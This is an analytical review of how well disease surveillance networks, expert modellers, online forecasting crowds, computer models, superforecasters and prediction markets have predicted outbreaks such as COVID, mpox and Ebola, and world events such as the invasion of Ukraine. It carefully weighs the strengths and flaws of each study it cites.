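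An early alert can still help a great deal if someone acts on it. If cases double every 3.5 days, the figure Peter Miller used in the Rootclaim debate, an epidemic grows more than threefold in six days. It is less certain that faster detection has reduced the harm from outbreaks in practice. Weets and colleagues, citing Chan's paper, call timely notification one of the strongest predictors of how well countries contain an outbreak. But a co-author of that paper, commenting on Allen's results in MDedge, wrote that there was not yet evidence that faster detection improves outcomes.

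### Informal reports in official systems

The International Health Regulations, revised after SARS and in force since 2007, allow the WHO to collect reports from non-government sources and ask countries to verify them. The WHO did this on 31 December 2019. A leak that reaches ProMED can therefore lead the WHO to officially question a government that would have preferred to say nothing.

It is hard to tell how much the new rules helped. Kluberg and colleagues found that outbreaks were discovered much faster after June 2007, when the rules took effect, but the improvement was largest when they used a dividing date around June 2005. The time to a public report did not clearly improve. Many countries are still far from the current target, which is to detect an outbreak within 7 days, notify the authorities within 1 more and respond within another 7 (Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues, *Strengthening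 Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*). Between 1996 and 2014 the median outbreak in Africa took 27 days to discover.

Institutions have mostly cooperated with the networks that professionals run. The CDC built an online map of dengue fever with HealthMap in 2010 and sponsored a HealthMap conference on digital disease detection in 2012. Sanders complained that nobody had invited FluTrackers, although one of its members asked and was told they could attend. She says the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre has always acknowledged the forum's work.

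ProMED was still publishing in October 2026, in English and Russian, and asking readers for donations. Boston University now runs a newer service with HealthMap, called BEACON, that combines human monitors with AI tools. At a tropical medicine conference in November 2026, BEACON's head, Nahid Bhadelia, described bird flu on an American mink farm and preliminary evidence that a cat had infected a person for the first time (Davis, 2026, *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks That Included Ebola, Avian Influenza, Measles*). The large studies of reporting delay end in 2014, too early to show whether AI has made such services faster.

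## Scored forecasts of epidemics by crowds, experts and models

ProMED's readers learned on 31 December 2019 that people in Wuhan had an unexplained pneumonia, but nobody could tell them how far it would spread. Predicting the size of an epidemic takes a different skill from noticing one. Since 2020 researchers have tested that skill by asking professional modellers, online forecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts, then comparing them with what happened. These studies are better evidence than stories about early warnings, because the researchers collected the forecasts before the outcome and kept the inaccurate ones. But the studies are small, and most cover a few months of one pandemic.

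### Disease modellers in early 2020

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), McAndrew and Reich ran 13 weekly surveys of professional infectious disease modelers from 18 February to 11 May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. They answered 73 questions about the US epidemic, 48 of which had answers that could later be measured. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weight and sent the results to state and federal health agencies.

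At the start of each week the experts predicted how many confirmed cases the country would have by Sunday. In the first four surveys the median of their combined forecast was on average 51 percent too low. In the other nine it was off by 2.5 percent on average, although overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that figure. From 9 March the experts received feedback on their earlier forecasts, which may have helped. By April the epidemic was also growing more slowly, which made it easier to predict.

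The best-known forecasting error came from the survey of 16 and 17 March, which asked how many cases the CDC would report on 29 March. The experts' central estimate was about 20,000, but the actual figure was 122,653. Hot Air (2020), an American political blog, highlighted the sixfold error. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a higher total of 139,061 from the survey's own records. The experts' combined 80 percent range was 10,500 to 81,500, and for 15 of the 18 experts, the total exceeded the highest number they had given.

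A fairly ordinary mistake about growth can produce an error of this size. The CDC had counted 4,226 cases by 16 March. The count would have reached 20,000 by 29 March if it had doubled about every six days, but it doubled about every 2.7 days. Some of the increase came from laboratories testing more people, and epidemiologists have no special ability to predict how much testing will grow.

The same experts forecast the year's death toll much better. In mid-March, when COVID had killed fewer than 100 Americans, they gave a 66 percent chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46 percent chance of more than 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that collected state figures, counted 336,802 by then. In late March, a computer model that the federal government used predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The experts' median forecast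 for the year was too low in all five surveys that included the question, but it was never below 150,000.

The experts' 90 percent ranges for weekly cases contained the true number all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, though a perfectly calibrated group would do this about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³). Like the models of the day, the experts also overestimated the share of infections that American testing had found. Their median estimates were between 6 and 16 percent, but the share may have been as low as 0.1 percent in early March, according to some later models.

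Individual experts were much less reliable than the group. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's case forecast scored worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers anyone had suggested. The combined forecast ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Giving more weight to experts with good records didn't clearly help, because few of them kept forecasting well from week to week.

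### Metaculus against the modellers

Metaculus users started answering the modellers' questions with the tenth survey, in April 2020, and Metaculus later published the scores. On the four questions that asked people to spread their probability over several ranges, the users' average Brier score was 0.30 and the experts' was 0.66, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible score. For example, the users gave a 63 percent probability to the correct range for confirmed American cases by 10 May, and the experts gave it 24 percent.

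Four other questions asked for a number. Metaculus's median missed by 11 percent on average and the experts' by 26 percent.

| Question (2020) | Outcome | Experts (error) | Metaculus (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths by 9 May | 72,527 | 69,945 (3.6%) | 63,700 (12.2%) |
| Illinois deaths by 9 May | 3,349 | 2,784 (16.9%) | 2,570 (23.3%) |
| Louisiana deaths by 9 May | 2,267 | 2,814 (24.1%) | 2,200 (3.0%) |
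| Georgia's new cases per day, week of 9 May | 659 | 1,044 (58.4%) | 702 (6.5%) |

The experts came closer on deaths in Illinois and in the country as a whole. Most of Metaculus's lead comes from Georgia, and without it the average errors are 13 percent for Metaculus and 15 percent for the experts. The experts had given two forecasts for Georgia, 1,044 if the state went on loosening its restrictions and 487 if it did not. Metaculus used 1,044, the less accurate of the two, in its comparison. The 487 forecast missed by 26 percent. McAndrew and Reich think its scenario was closer to what happened, because Georgia extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. But many Georgian businesses had reopened by then, so it is debatable which scenario came true.

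Metaculus left a ninth question out of these averages because its users disagreed about what it meant. It asked how many cases a particular spreadsheet would show at 4 p.m. on 26 April. Some users expected the spreadsheet to include that day's cases by then, and others predicted the previous day's total. Metaculus scored 1.10 on this question and the experts scored 0.73. With it added to the other four, the averages are 0.46 for Metaculus and 0.68 for the experts, so Metaculus is still ahead.

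The published tables are also inconsistent. On one question, the experts score 0.67 in one table and 0.77 in the other. The table that includes the disputed question omits one of the other questions, which is why its averages are 0.51 and 0.73. Metaculus is ahead in both tables.

A more serious weakness is that all the questions concerned the same country within a few weeks. At least two were about its running total of cases on successive Sundays, so whoever judged the growth rate well one week was likely to do well the next. The comparison is good evidence that Metaculus users could predict the next week or two of a settled epidemic at least as well as professional modellers. It doesn't show who would have done better in early March, because Metaculus had not yet joined.

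The experts did better on one longer-range forecast. In early May, according to Recchia and colleagues, the experts' median forecast for American deaths by the end of 2020 was 256,000 and Metaculus's was 197,000. These were 24 and 42 percent below the COVID Tracking Project's count, respectively. Both groups' 80 percent ranges contained the outcome, but the experts' range, 118,000 to 1.2 million, was too wide to be much use for planning.

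### Experts and the general public

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. The experts, recruited through social media, were mainly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone answered four questions about what the situation would be at the end of the year. The researchers also looked separately at the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

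| Median answer | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate public | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were closest on every question, but they expected well under half the deaths that occurred. They were also overconfident. For each of the four questions, people gave a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer, so well-calibrated ranges would have contained about three of the answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, the numerate group's 0.7 and the whole public's 0.5.

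Only the number of deaths was counted directly. The other three outcomes are estimates that rely on work by Imperial College London later in 2020. The experts may also have done well on the death rate simply because they had read early estimates of it. The public's answers were inconsistent with each other, since 20,000 deaths among 250,000 infections would be 80 per 1,000, twice the rate the public gave when asked directly.

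This is strong evidence that experts forecast better than the general public, but members of online forecasting communities have more practice at forecasting than most people. Recchia and colleagues made the same distinction. They cited Metaculus's results and declined to conclude that experts without forecasting practice would beat large groups of practised amateurs.

### Crowds and computer models

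Most of the forecasts that governments used during the pandemic came from computer models. Research groups sent these forecasts every week to shared websites called forecast hubs, which combined them, often by taking the median. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues also sent a hub the combined forecasts of a group of people, from October 2020 to March 2021. For *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues did the same from May to August 2021, collecting the forecasts through a public tournament with small cash prizes.

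Both studies collected forecasts of the full range of possible outcomes and graded them with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. For a range that should contain the outcome 80 percent of the time, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. A forecast of 100 to 200 cases scores 100 if there are 150 cases and 400 if there are 230. A more cautious forecast of 50 to 300 scores 250 in both cases. The weighted interval score combines the scores for many such ranges with the error of the median.

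The table shows the crowd's score divided by the combined models' score for forecasts two weeks ahead. A figure below 1 means the crowd did better.

| Place and scale | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, ordinary scale | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, logarithmic scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In Germany and Poland, people forecast cases better than the models did, but the models forecast deaths better. Cases depended on events that a model may not include. Germany began a partial lockdown and tightened its testing rules in November 2020, and the crowd adjusted to the new trend faster than the models. Deaths mostly follow from cases that doctors have already reported, and models can estimate that delay better than people can.

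The British study did not find the same split. Participants who forecast deaths directly did 11 percent better than the models on the ordinary scale and about equally well on the logarithmic one. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, list the study among those in which people did worse on deaths, but the differences in it were small.

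The result on cases depends on how the researchers measured errors. On the ordinary scale, forecasts around the July peak made up most of the total error, because errors are largest when numbers are large. The models tended to predict fewer cases than the crowd, so they overshot by less when cases fell. The logarithmic scale measures errors as ratios, which can change which forecast is better. If there are 100,000 cases, a forecast of 60,000 is better than one of 150,000 on the ordinary scale, because it is off by 40,000 rather than 50,000. It is worse on the logarithmic scale, because the outcome was 1.67 times the forecast, while the forecast of 150,000 was only 1.5 times the outcome. A hospital manager counting beds may prefer the ordinary scale, and someone watching for an epidemic to take off may prefer the logarithmic one.

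The crowds in these studies were small and included professional modellers, so we can't learn much about amateurs from their results. In Germany and Poland, 32 people took part, 17 of whom described themselves as experts, and a typical forecast combined the views of six. Most participants forecast only once, and the only two who forecast every week were co-authors of the study. The British tournament attracted 90 people, with a median of 17 a week, and the study's authors made 22 percent of the forecasts.

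An American study, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), relied much more on ordinary forecasting sites. It combined forecasts from 71 Metaculus users and 333 users of Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company Good Judgment, once a month from January to June 2021. The combined forecast had an average error of 33.5 percent for weekly cases, compared with 32.8 percent for the American hub's models. For weekly deaths, the crowd's average error was 7 percent and the models' was 10 percent. The crowd was closer on three of six case forecasts and four of six death forecasts, so the two were about level. Forecasters were much worse at predicting how common new variants of the virus would become, with an average error of 57 percent.

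McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, then combined the two crowds' forecasts with the models'. Adding the crowds improved the case forecasts but not the death forecasts. The evidence for the improvement is weak because it rests on only six monthly forecasts. Many people had skipped surveys, so the researchers tried ten ways of filling the gaps. The best gave a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.043), but with ten attempts one such result could easily be luck. A simpler method, which dropped anyone who had missed a forecast and weighted the rest equally, gave a smaller improvement that could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

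### Less familiar diseases

By 2021 COVID was less novel, because forecasters had a year of data to learn from. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier research by David Farrow and others that suggests novelty matters. In that research, people beat computer models on two ordinary American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had been rare in the Americas until then.

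In May 2022 mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, began spreading through countries where it was rare. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues posted six questions on Metaculus within two weeks of the first reported case in London (*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, 2024). By the end of July, 442 people had made 1,275 forecasts. The researchers also emailed specialists, but only one said they had taken part.

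Most people's forecasts were too low. The value they rated most likely tended to be near the latest official count, and the count kept rising. The crowd's combined forecast still beat three computer models, which assumed no change, a steady trend and regular doubling, for forecasts two to eight weeks ahead. For forecasts one week ahead, the no-change model did better than the crowd.

The three models were weak competition because the researchers chose them as simple baselines, not serious attempts to predict mpox. The design of the Metaculus website may also have contributed to the crowd's success. Several questions used a logarithmic scale, which stretches the upper end of a forecast, so people may have given very large numbers more probability than they intended. Metaculus also did not let users give any value a probability of zero, so the forecasts included some impossible values. A week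 before the question about Canada closed, the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of 38 cases or fewer, although Canada had already counted 260.

The sixth question was whether the WHO would declare an international emergency before 2023. It did so on 23 July, after the crowd's forecast had stayed at about 40 percent for three weeks. That forecast scores 0.36 on the yes/no scale, worse than a forecast of 50 percent would have. But the WHO's director-general declared the emergency although most of its advisers opposed this, so 40 percent may have been reasonable.

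Ebola is a better test of specialists because the experts knew the area. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020 caused more than 3,300 cases. During its final months, Munday and colleagues interviewed 15 experts, eight of whom worked for the WHO. In about half of the 40 interviews, the expert was in the outbreak area or had been there within the past two weeks. Each expert forecast the next month's cases in each health district by spreading 20 chips, each worth 5 percent, over ranges of case numbers. The researchers compared these forecasts with those of two computer models. One assumed that infection passes more often between large populations that are close together, and the other that it passes only between neighbouring districts.

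As a group, the experts had about the same Brier scores as the models. Twelve of the 15 experts overestimated the chance of small outbreaks of two or more cases and underestimated the chance of large ones. In January 2020 the group gave no chance of 20 or more cases in the town of Beni, which had 22. The models had a small advantage because they used data up to the start of each month, while some experts gave their forecasts up to two weeks earlier.

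Local knowledge helped experts forecast Ebola in unexpected places. They could add districts not on the researchers' list. In December, two of the ten experts interviewed each gave a 50 percent chance of at least two cases in a district that most of the others had overlooked. Those districts, Butembo and Katwa, both had more than two. For districts outside the list, the experts' combined forecast beat the models every month. No district reported a case in March, as the experts had broadly expected, while the models did badly that month.

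Munday and colleagues think the experts overestimated small outbreaks out of caution, which is sensible when deciding where to send vaccination teams but makes probabilities less accurate.

### Targets, horizons and experts

Crowds beat models in some comparisons and lose in others, partly because the things they predict are so different. A forecast of reported cases is also a forecast of how many people will get tested. Adalja (2026) estimates in *The Count Is the Floor* that the United States has probably had more than 20,000 measles cases this year, while the official count in early November was 5,182. If that estimate is right, a correct forecast of infections would have been about four times the official count. People who follow the news can allow for a change in testing rules, but a model that uses only past counts can't.

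Deaths are easier to calculate from cases when the proportion of patients who die stays stable. In the British study, some participants forecast how many people each infected person would infect, and a program turned their answers into cases and deaths. The resulting death forecasts scored 2.1 times as badly as the hub's models on the ordinary scale. The program assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to cases that participants couldn't change, although vaccination was probably changing the real ratio at the time.

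Some epidemics may also be harder to predict than others. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, published in 2026, reports that California's flu seasons were more predictable when more people went into hospital. If so, a group scored on a severe winter will look better than an equally skilled group scored on a mild one.

Epidemics are harder to forecast further ahead because small errors about growth compound. Suppose one forecaster thinks cases double every five days and another thinks they double every seven. After one week, the first forecast is about a third higher than the second. After four weeks, it is three times as high, at 48 times today's cases compared with 16. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, also from 2026, repeats the common view that accuracy falls rapidly beyond about a month.

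People seem to be bad at allowing for the greater uncertainty of more distant forecasts. In Germany and Poland, the crowd's 90 percent ranges for cases contained the outcome 55 percent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 percent of the time four weeks ahead, because participants hardly widened their ranges for the later dates. In Britain, the models clearly beat the crowd on cases at four weeks, when the crowd's score was 1.21 times theirs on the ordinary scale (lower is better).

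The choice of experts affects the results less consistently. The British study combined the forecasts of self-described experts and non-experts separately. For cases two weeks ahead, the experts did slightly better on both the ordinary and logarithmic scales. For deaths, they did better on the ordinary scale but worse on the logarithmic one. Combining everyone's forecasts gave better results than either group alone, as expected when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out in the average.

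"Expert" also means something different in each study. McAndrew and Reich recruited professional modellers, Recchia and colleagues included any clinician or statistician who volunteered, and Munday and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on the outbreak. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, Davies and Ferris (2022) ran two small COVID tournaments for public health trainees in England, with 17 participants in the first and nine in the second. Most participants beat the benchmark, but the study did not include a crowd of amateurs.

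Specialists may have more of an advantage when a question depends on biology. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public health experts estimated the chance that H3, one of the main types of seasonal flu, would dominate. Their probabilities were closer to the outcome than those of a simple computer model. This is weak evidence because it covers a single outcome and the model was deliberately basic.

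### Forecasts made in 2026

Institutions now routinely collect outside forecasts. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) assesses weekly flu forecasts that the agency requested from academic, industry and government teams. This makes a comparison between institutions and outsiders harder to define, because the agency's best forecast may be an average that includes the outsiders' forecasts.

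Online forecasters still publish probabilities for outbreaks as they happen. In October 2026 a technician at a Siberian laboratory died, reportedly of plague. Alexander (2026), in *Top Forecasters On The Plague*, quotes Sentinel, a team of forecasters with strong tournament records, as giving a 0.7 percent chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months. Sentinel thought the more alarmed commentators online were mostly wrong.

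Sentinel's forecast has a number and a deadline, which most of the warnings about COVID lacked, but its outcome will probably be weak evidence of its accuracy. If there is no large outbreak, Sentinel will get a Brier score of 0.00005, and someone who gave a 5 percent chance will get 0.0025. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, although the second forecaster thought a large outbreak was seven times as likely. It would take hundreds of similar forecasts to find out which forecaster was better calibrated.

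## Tournaments and prediction markets on world events

In 2011 the US government began collecting enough forecasts to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a four-year tournament in which five academic and industry teams predicted world events, such as whether a government would fall by a given date. The agency wanted better ways to collect many people's judgements, weight them and combine them into one forecast. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of members of the public. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, the team was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the other four.

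### How the project found its best forecasters

Participants could change their forecasts at any time. The project gave each day's forecast a Brier score, then averaged the scores over the days a question was open and then over all the questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Leech, Yagudin and their research consultancy, Arb, points out a flaw in this rule. A question about whether something will happen by a certain date closes early if it happens, so people can improve their scores by exaggerating the chance. Suppose a question runs for two days, and the event has a 20 percent chance of happening on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 20 percent chance on the second. The honest forecast on the first morning is 36 percent, but a forecast of about 47 percent has the best expected score, because that morning's forecast counts for the whole score if the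 event happens on the first day and for only half otherwise.

Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2 percent of participants superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Their scores improved the following year, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if the superforecasters had reached the top by luck. Better teammates may explain some of the improvement, but skill probably explains a good part of it. The project also gave some participants less than an hour of training a year in avoiding common errors of judgement. They stayed more accurate than the others for the whole nine-month season, so people can apparently learn some of the skill.

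The project's best method of combining forecasts, called All Surveys Logit, took people's most recent forecasts and gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. A common formula for this last step is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the combined forecast and a is a number above 1 chosen from past data. If a is 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. This makes sense when people have different evidence: if several people each reach 70 percent for separate reasons, the reasons together justify more confidence than any of them has alone. If they all read the same article, the adjustment only makes them overconfident.

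### The 30 percent claim

On 1 November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. His source was a participant in the project. The figure spread widely, and people usually supported it with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues.

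Goldstein's paper can't have been Ignatius's source. It compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler note that fewer than 20 percent had closed when his column appeared. They suggest he may have seen the previous year's results, but they don't know. Much of the information about the analysts' forecasts is still classified.

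The analysts traded with each other in a prediction market on a classified network. The study scored the Good Judgment Project's volunteers in several ways, and the results depend heavily on how it combined their forecasts.

| Forecasts compared with the analysts' market | Result |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' forecasts, combined by the project's best method | 34.7 percent better |
| Volunteers trading in their own prediction market | About 10 percent better, not statistically significant |
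| Plain average of the volunteers' forecasts | Notably worse |
| Superforecasters alone | Not measured |

The 34.7 percent comes from average scores of about 0.15 for the volunteers and 0.23 for the analysts. Leech and Yagudin consider the comparison between the two markets the fair one. Nobody knows how well the analysts would have done if their forecasts had been weighted and adjusted like the volunteers'. The researchers also picked the winning method from about twenty after seeing the results. This probably mattered little, since they reported that several others came within 2 percent of it.

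In a fair comparison, the volunteers still did about as well as professionals who had access to secrets, which is impressive. But the professionals may not have been specialists in what they were forecasting. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting in government, said in a comment on Arb's review that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. He also cited experiments in which people trusted information more because it was secret, so the professionals' access may not have helped them as much as expected.

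Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied that the project's best methods beat the analysts' market by 34.7 percent, but they accepted that no strict like-for-like comparison exists and admitted that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. Their main new evidence came from the tournament's fourth year, when superforecasters had their own prediction market, which was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market a year earlier, so they argued that this indirect comparison is the closest anyone can come to comparing superforecasters with analysts.

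Their evidence suggests that a market can work very well if its traders are good enough, which is evidence against blaming the analysts' whole deficit on their market. But the evidence combines results from two different sets of questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't prove that they are equally good.

### Forecasters and specialists

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, is the other common source for the idea that amateurs match experts. It found that specialists in a region forecast its future little better than people he called dilettantes. But the dilettantes in the main experiment were also experts with doctorates, working just outside their own area, and undergraduates did far worse than either group. When Leech checked the book, he found that most people, including himself, had misremembered it.

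Few studies have compared a crowd of experienced forecasters with a crowd of experts. In the best comparison that Arb's review found, the forecasting company Hypermind tracked both groups on 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters did 3 percent better than the expert average, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best.

The forecasters' three percent lead is very small. If the experts' average Brier score was 0.20, the forecasters' would have been 0.194, a gap of 0.006. By MacKay's rule of thumb, if two groups' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the gap over 217 independent questions must be about 0.014 before luck becomes an implausible explanation, and questions about diseases are seldom independent. According to the Institute for Progress article, the experts had also chosen to take part in forecasting, so a typical expert might have done worse.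 The finding that people with both kinds of experience did best is more useful to an agency, which could train its own specialists to forecast.

Leech and Yagudin concluded that the best forecasters probably have a small advantage over specialists on subjects like politics. Yagudin helps lead a group of professional forecasters, so he had some reason to want that advantage to be larger. Leech and Yagudin thought specialists might have more of an advantage in technical subjects such as machine learning.

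### Ukraine

The clearest recent failure of an online forecasting community came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. According to Leech and Yagudin, US intelligence described the risk as "notable" from early December 2021, and later as "very high". Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 50 percent or less until mid-February. On 18 February they put the chance of Russian troops entering Kyiv at 15 percent. A week later, Russian soldiers had reached the city's northern districts, which would give that forecast a Brier score of about 0.72.

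American officials therefore warned of an invasion about ten weeks before the crowd thought one more likely than not. This gap overstates how much they disagreed, because a "notable" risk might mean 20 percent, and Metaculus users may have agreed with that in December. But the officials also became confident, correctly, sooner than the crowd did.

Forecasters on Metaculus could read the American warnings but not the intelligence behind them. They had some reason to be sceptical, because American agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and in early 2022 French military intelligence thought an invasion unlikely. Practice at forecasting did not settle which government to believe. Traders who risked their own money weren't much quicker, since Russian shares crashed only about a week before the invasion.

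The invasion of Ukraine shows that a crowd working from public information can be at a serious disadvantage when a few people hold the decisive evidence, such as a government's secret plans. It can't show that intelligence agencies usually forecast better, because it is a single case, and one that someone looking for an institutional success would naturally choose. Likewise, COVID alone can't show the opposite.

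### How a market sets a price

The case for prediction markets rests on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices combine scattered knowledge better than a central planner could. In 2007 a group of scholars that included Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", as the magazine Asterisk recounts.

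A typical contract pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance will pay 60 cents, because they expect to make 10 cents on average. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody wants to trade further.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the price is not the traders' average opinion. Traders with more money have more influence. If every trader bets the share of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, the price equals the average of their opinions weighted by their money. For example, if a trader with $900 believes an event has a 40 percent chance and another with $100 believes it has a 90 percent chance, the price would be 45 cents, although the plain average of their opinions is 65 percent. This weighting improves the forecast if traders became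 rich by predicting well, but not if they brought the money from elsewhere.

Several things can keep a price wrong even when some traders know better:

- **Thin markets.** If a contract is five cents too cheap and only 200 are for sale, buying them all earns about $10. Few people will spend an evening on research for that.
- **Fees.** If the platform takes two cents per contract, nobody profits from correcting an error smaller than that.
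- **Unlikely events.** Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening within a year and its contract costs 4 cents. Betting against it costs 96 cents and returns a dollar 99 times in 100, a gain of about 3.1 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent, nobody has a reason to make the bet, so the price can stay at four times the true chance.

Market prices for long shots tend to be too high. Undark (2026) reports that political scientist Christopher Wlezien documented markets overvaluing underdogs in American elections. Wlezien uses prediction markets, but he thinks ranking them against opinion polls is silly, because polls record what people want while markets predict what will happen.

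Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. When someone spends money to push a price the wrong way, other traders can profit by pushing it back, so manipulation should fail in a large market. In a small market, the manipulator may have more money than all the traders who notice, so the price can stay wrong.

For years most prediction markets were small. In 2022 American regulators ordered PredictIt, one of the largest, to close its US business, though it won a temporary reprieve. In May 2024 Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* still treated their unpopularity as a puzzle. Monthly trading has since grown from millions of dollars to billions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Most of the growth came from two companies: Kalshi, which an American regulator supervises, and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency. Much of this money is bet on things other than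 world affairs. Sport made up 81 percent of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's, and one Polymarket contract drew $686,000 in bets on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week.

### Does the money matter?

Supporters of these companies often argue that prices are accurate because traders can lose money, but the evidence for this is mixed. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, disagrees with them in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026). In 2003 Congress killed a Pentagon plan for a market on geopolitical events, whose defenders insisted that forecasting needed real money. Soon afterwards, Servan-Schreiber compared real-money and play-money markets on American football and found no significant difference in accuracy. Arb's review cites a 2006 study in which real-money markets did better on subjects other than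 sport, and a 2008 study that found the two comparable for football in Europe.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, tested whether adding money to a market makes it more accurate. Because people prefer to bet on subjects that interest them, which may be easier or harder to predict, comparing large markets with small ones would not answer this. Decker instead used Polymarket's records of what each account bought to see where people spent their winnings. Suppose two traders take opposite sides of an even bet on an election, and one otherwise bets on New York's weather while the other bets on basketball. The winner will probably put some of the money into their other favourite subject, so chance determines which subject gets the extra money. Decker found that these windfalls did not change prices or accuracy in the short run. Extra money may still matter in the long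 run, since the prospect of a bigger market could persuade people to build better forecasting methods.

### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues published the largest test of such forecasts so far in PNAS. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts covering ten years and twelve subjects, on questions that took from a few hours to several years to resolve. The forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (a market that uses play money) and Metaculus, which is not a prediction market, as Metaculus notes in *Less Noise, More Truth*.

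Gilead's team found that calibration was very good overall, meaning that events with a forecast probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), this was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy improved as the deadline approached, mostly because people became better at telling which events would happen.

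Tabarrok (2026) wrote of the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, "Can't beat that." The result is strong evidence that people can usually take these probabilities at face value, but a forecaster who knows only the base rate can also be perfectly calibrated, as in Brier's example of rain. An earlier draft of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious, describing the platforms' estimates as informative.

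Decker uses sport to argue that a less well calibrated forecast can be the better one. Suppose every match has one winner and one loser, and one market gives every team a 50 percent chance of winning. Another market gives one team in each match a 100 percent chance and is wrong 1 percent of the time. The second market is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01 instead of 0.25.

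Decker therefore used Brier scores to compare market prices with other forecasts of the same events. Prediction markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting markets. On geopolitical questions, they beat ViEWS, a conflict forecast from Uppsala University. This is some of the best evidence of the markets' skill at forecasting world events, and one of the few direct comparisons with an established academic forecast. The comparison may not be entirely fair, though, because ViEWS is designed to predict the number of combat deaths. Decker also says he can't tell how much the markets add to what people would otherwise have known.

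The PNAS study found that the platforms consistently gave too high a probability to events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low a probability to events involving elections. These errors can cancel out in an overall average. For example, if conflict events given a 30 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time, and election events given the same chance happen 40 percent of the time, an equal mix of the two will look perfectly calibrated.

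Online forecasters usually overestimated the risk of war, but before the invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus users underestimated it. Lowering their forecasts to correct for the usual bias would have made them less accurate in January 2022, even if the same correction improves accuracy on average over hundreds of small crises.

The study also compared the platforms' forecasts only with actual outcomes, so it can't show whether the platforms forecast better than governments or specialists. Evidence from particular subjects is mixed. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*. The finance researcher Richard Borghesi told Scientific American that prices are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge (*How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*).

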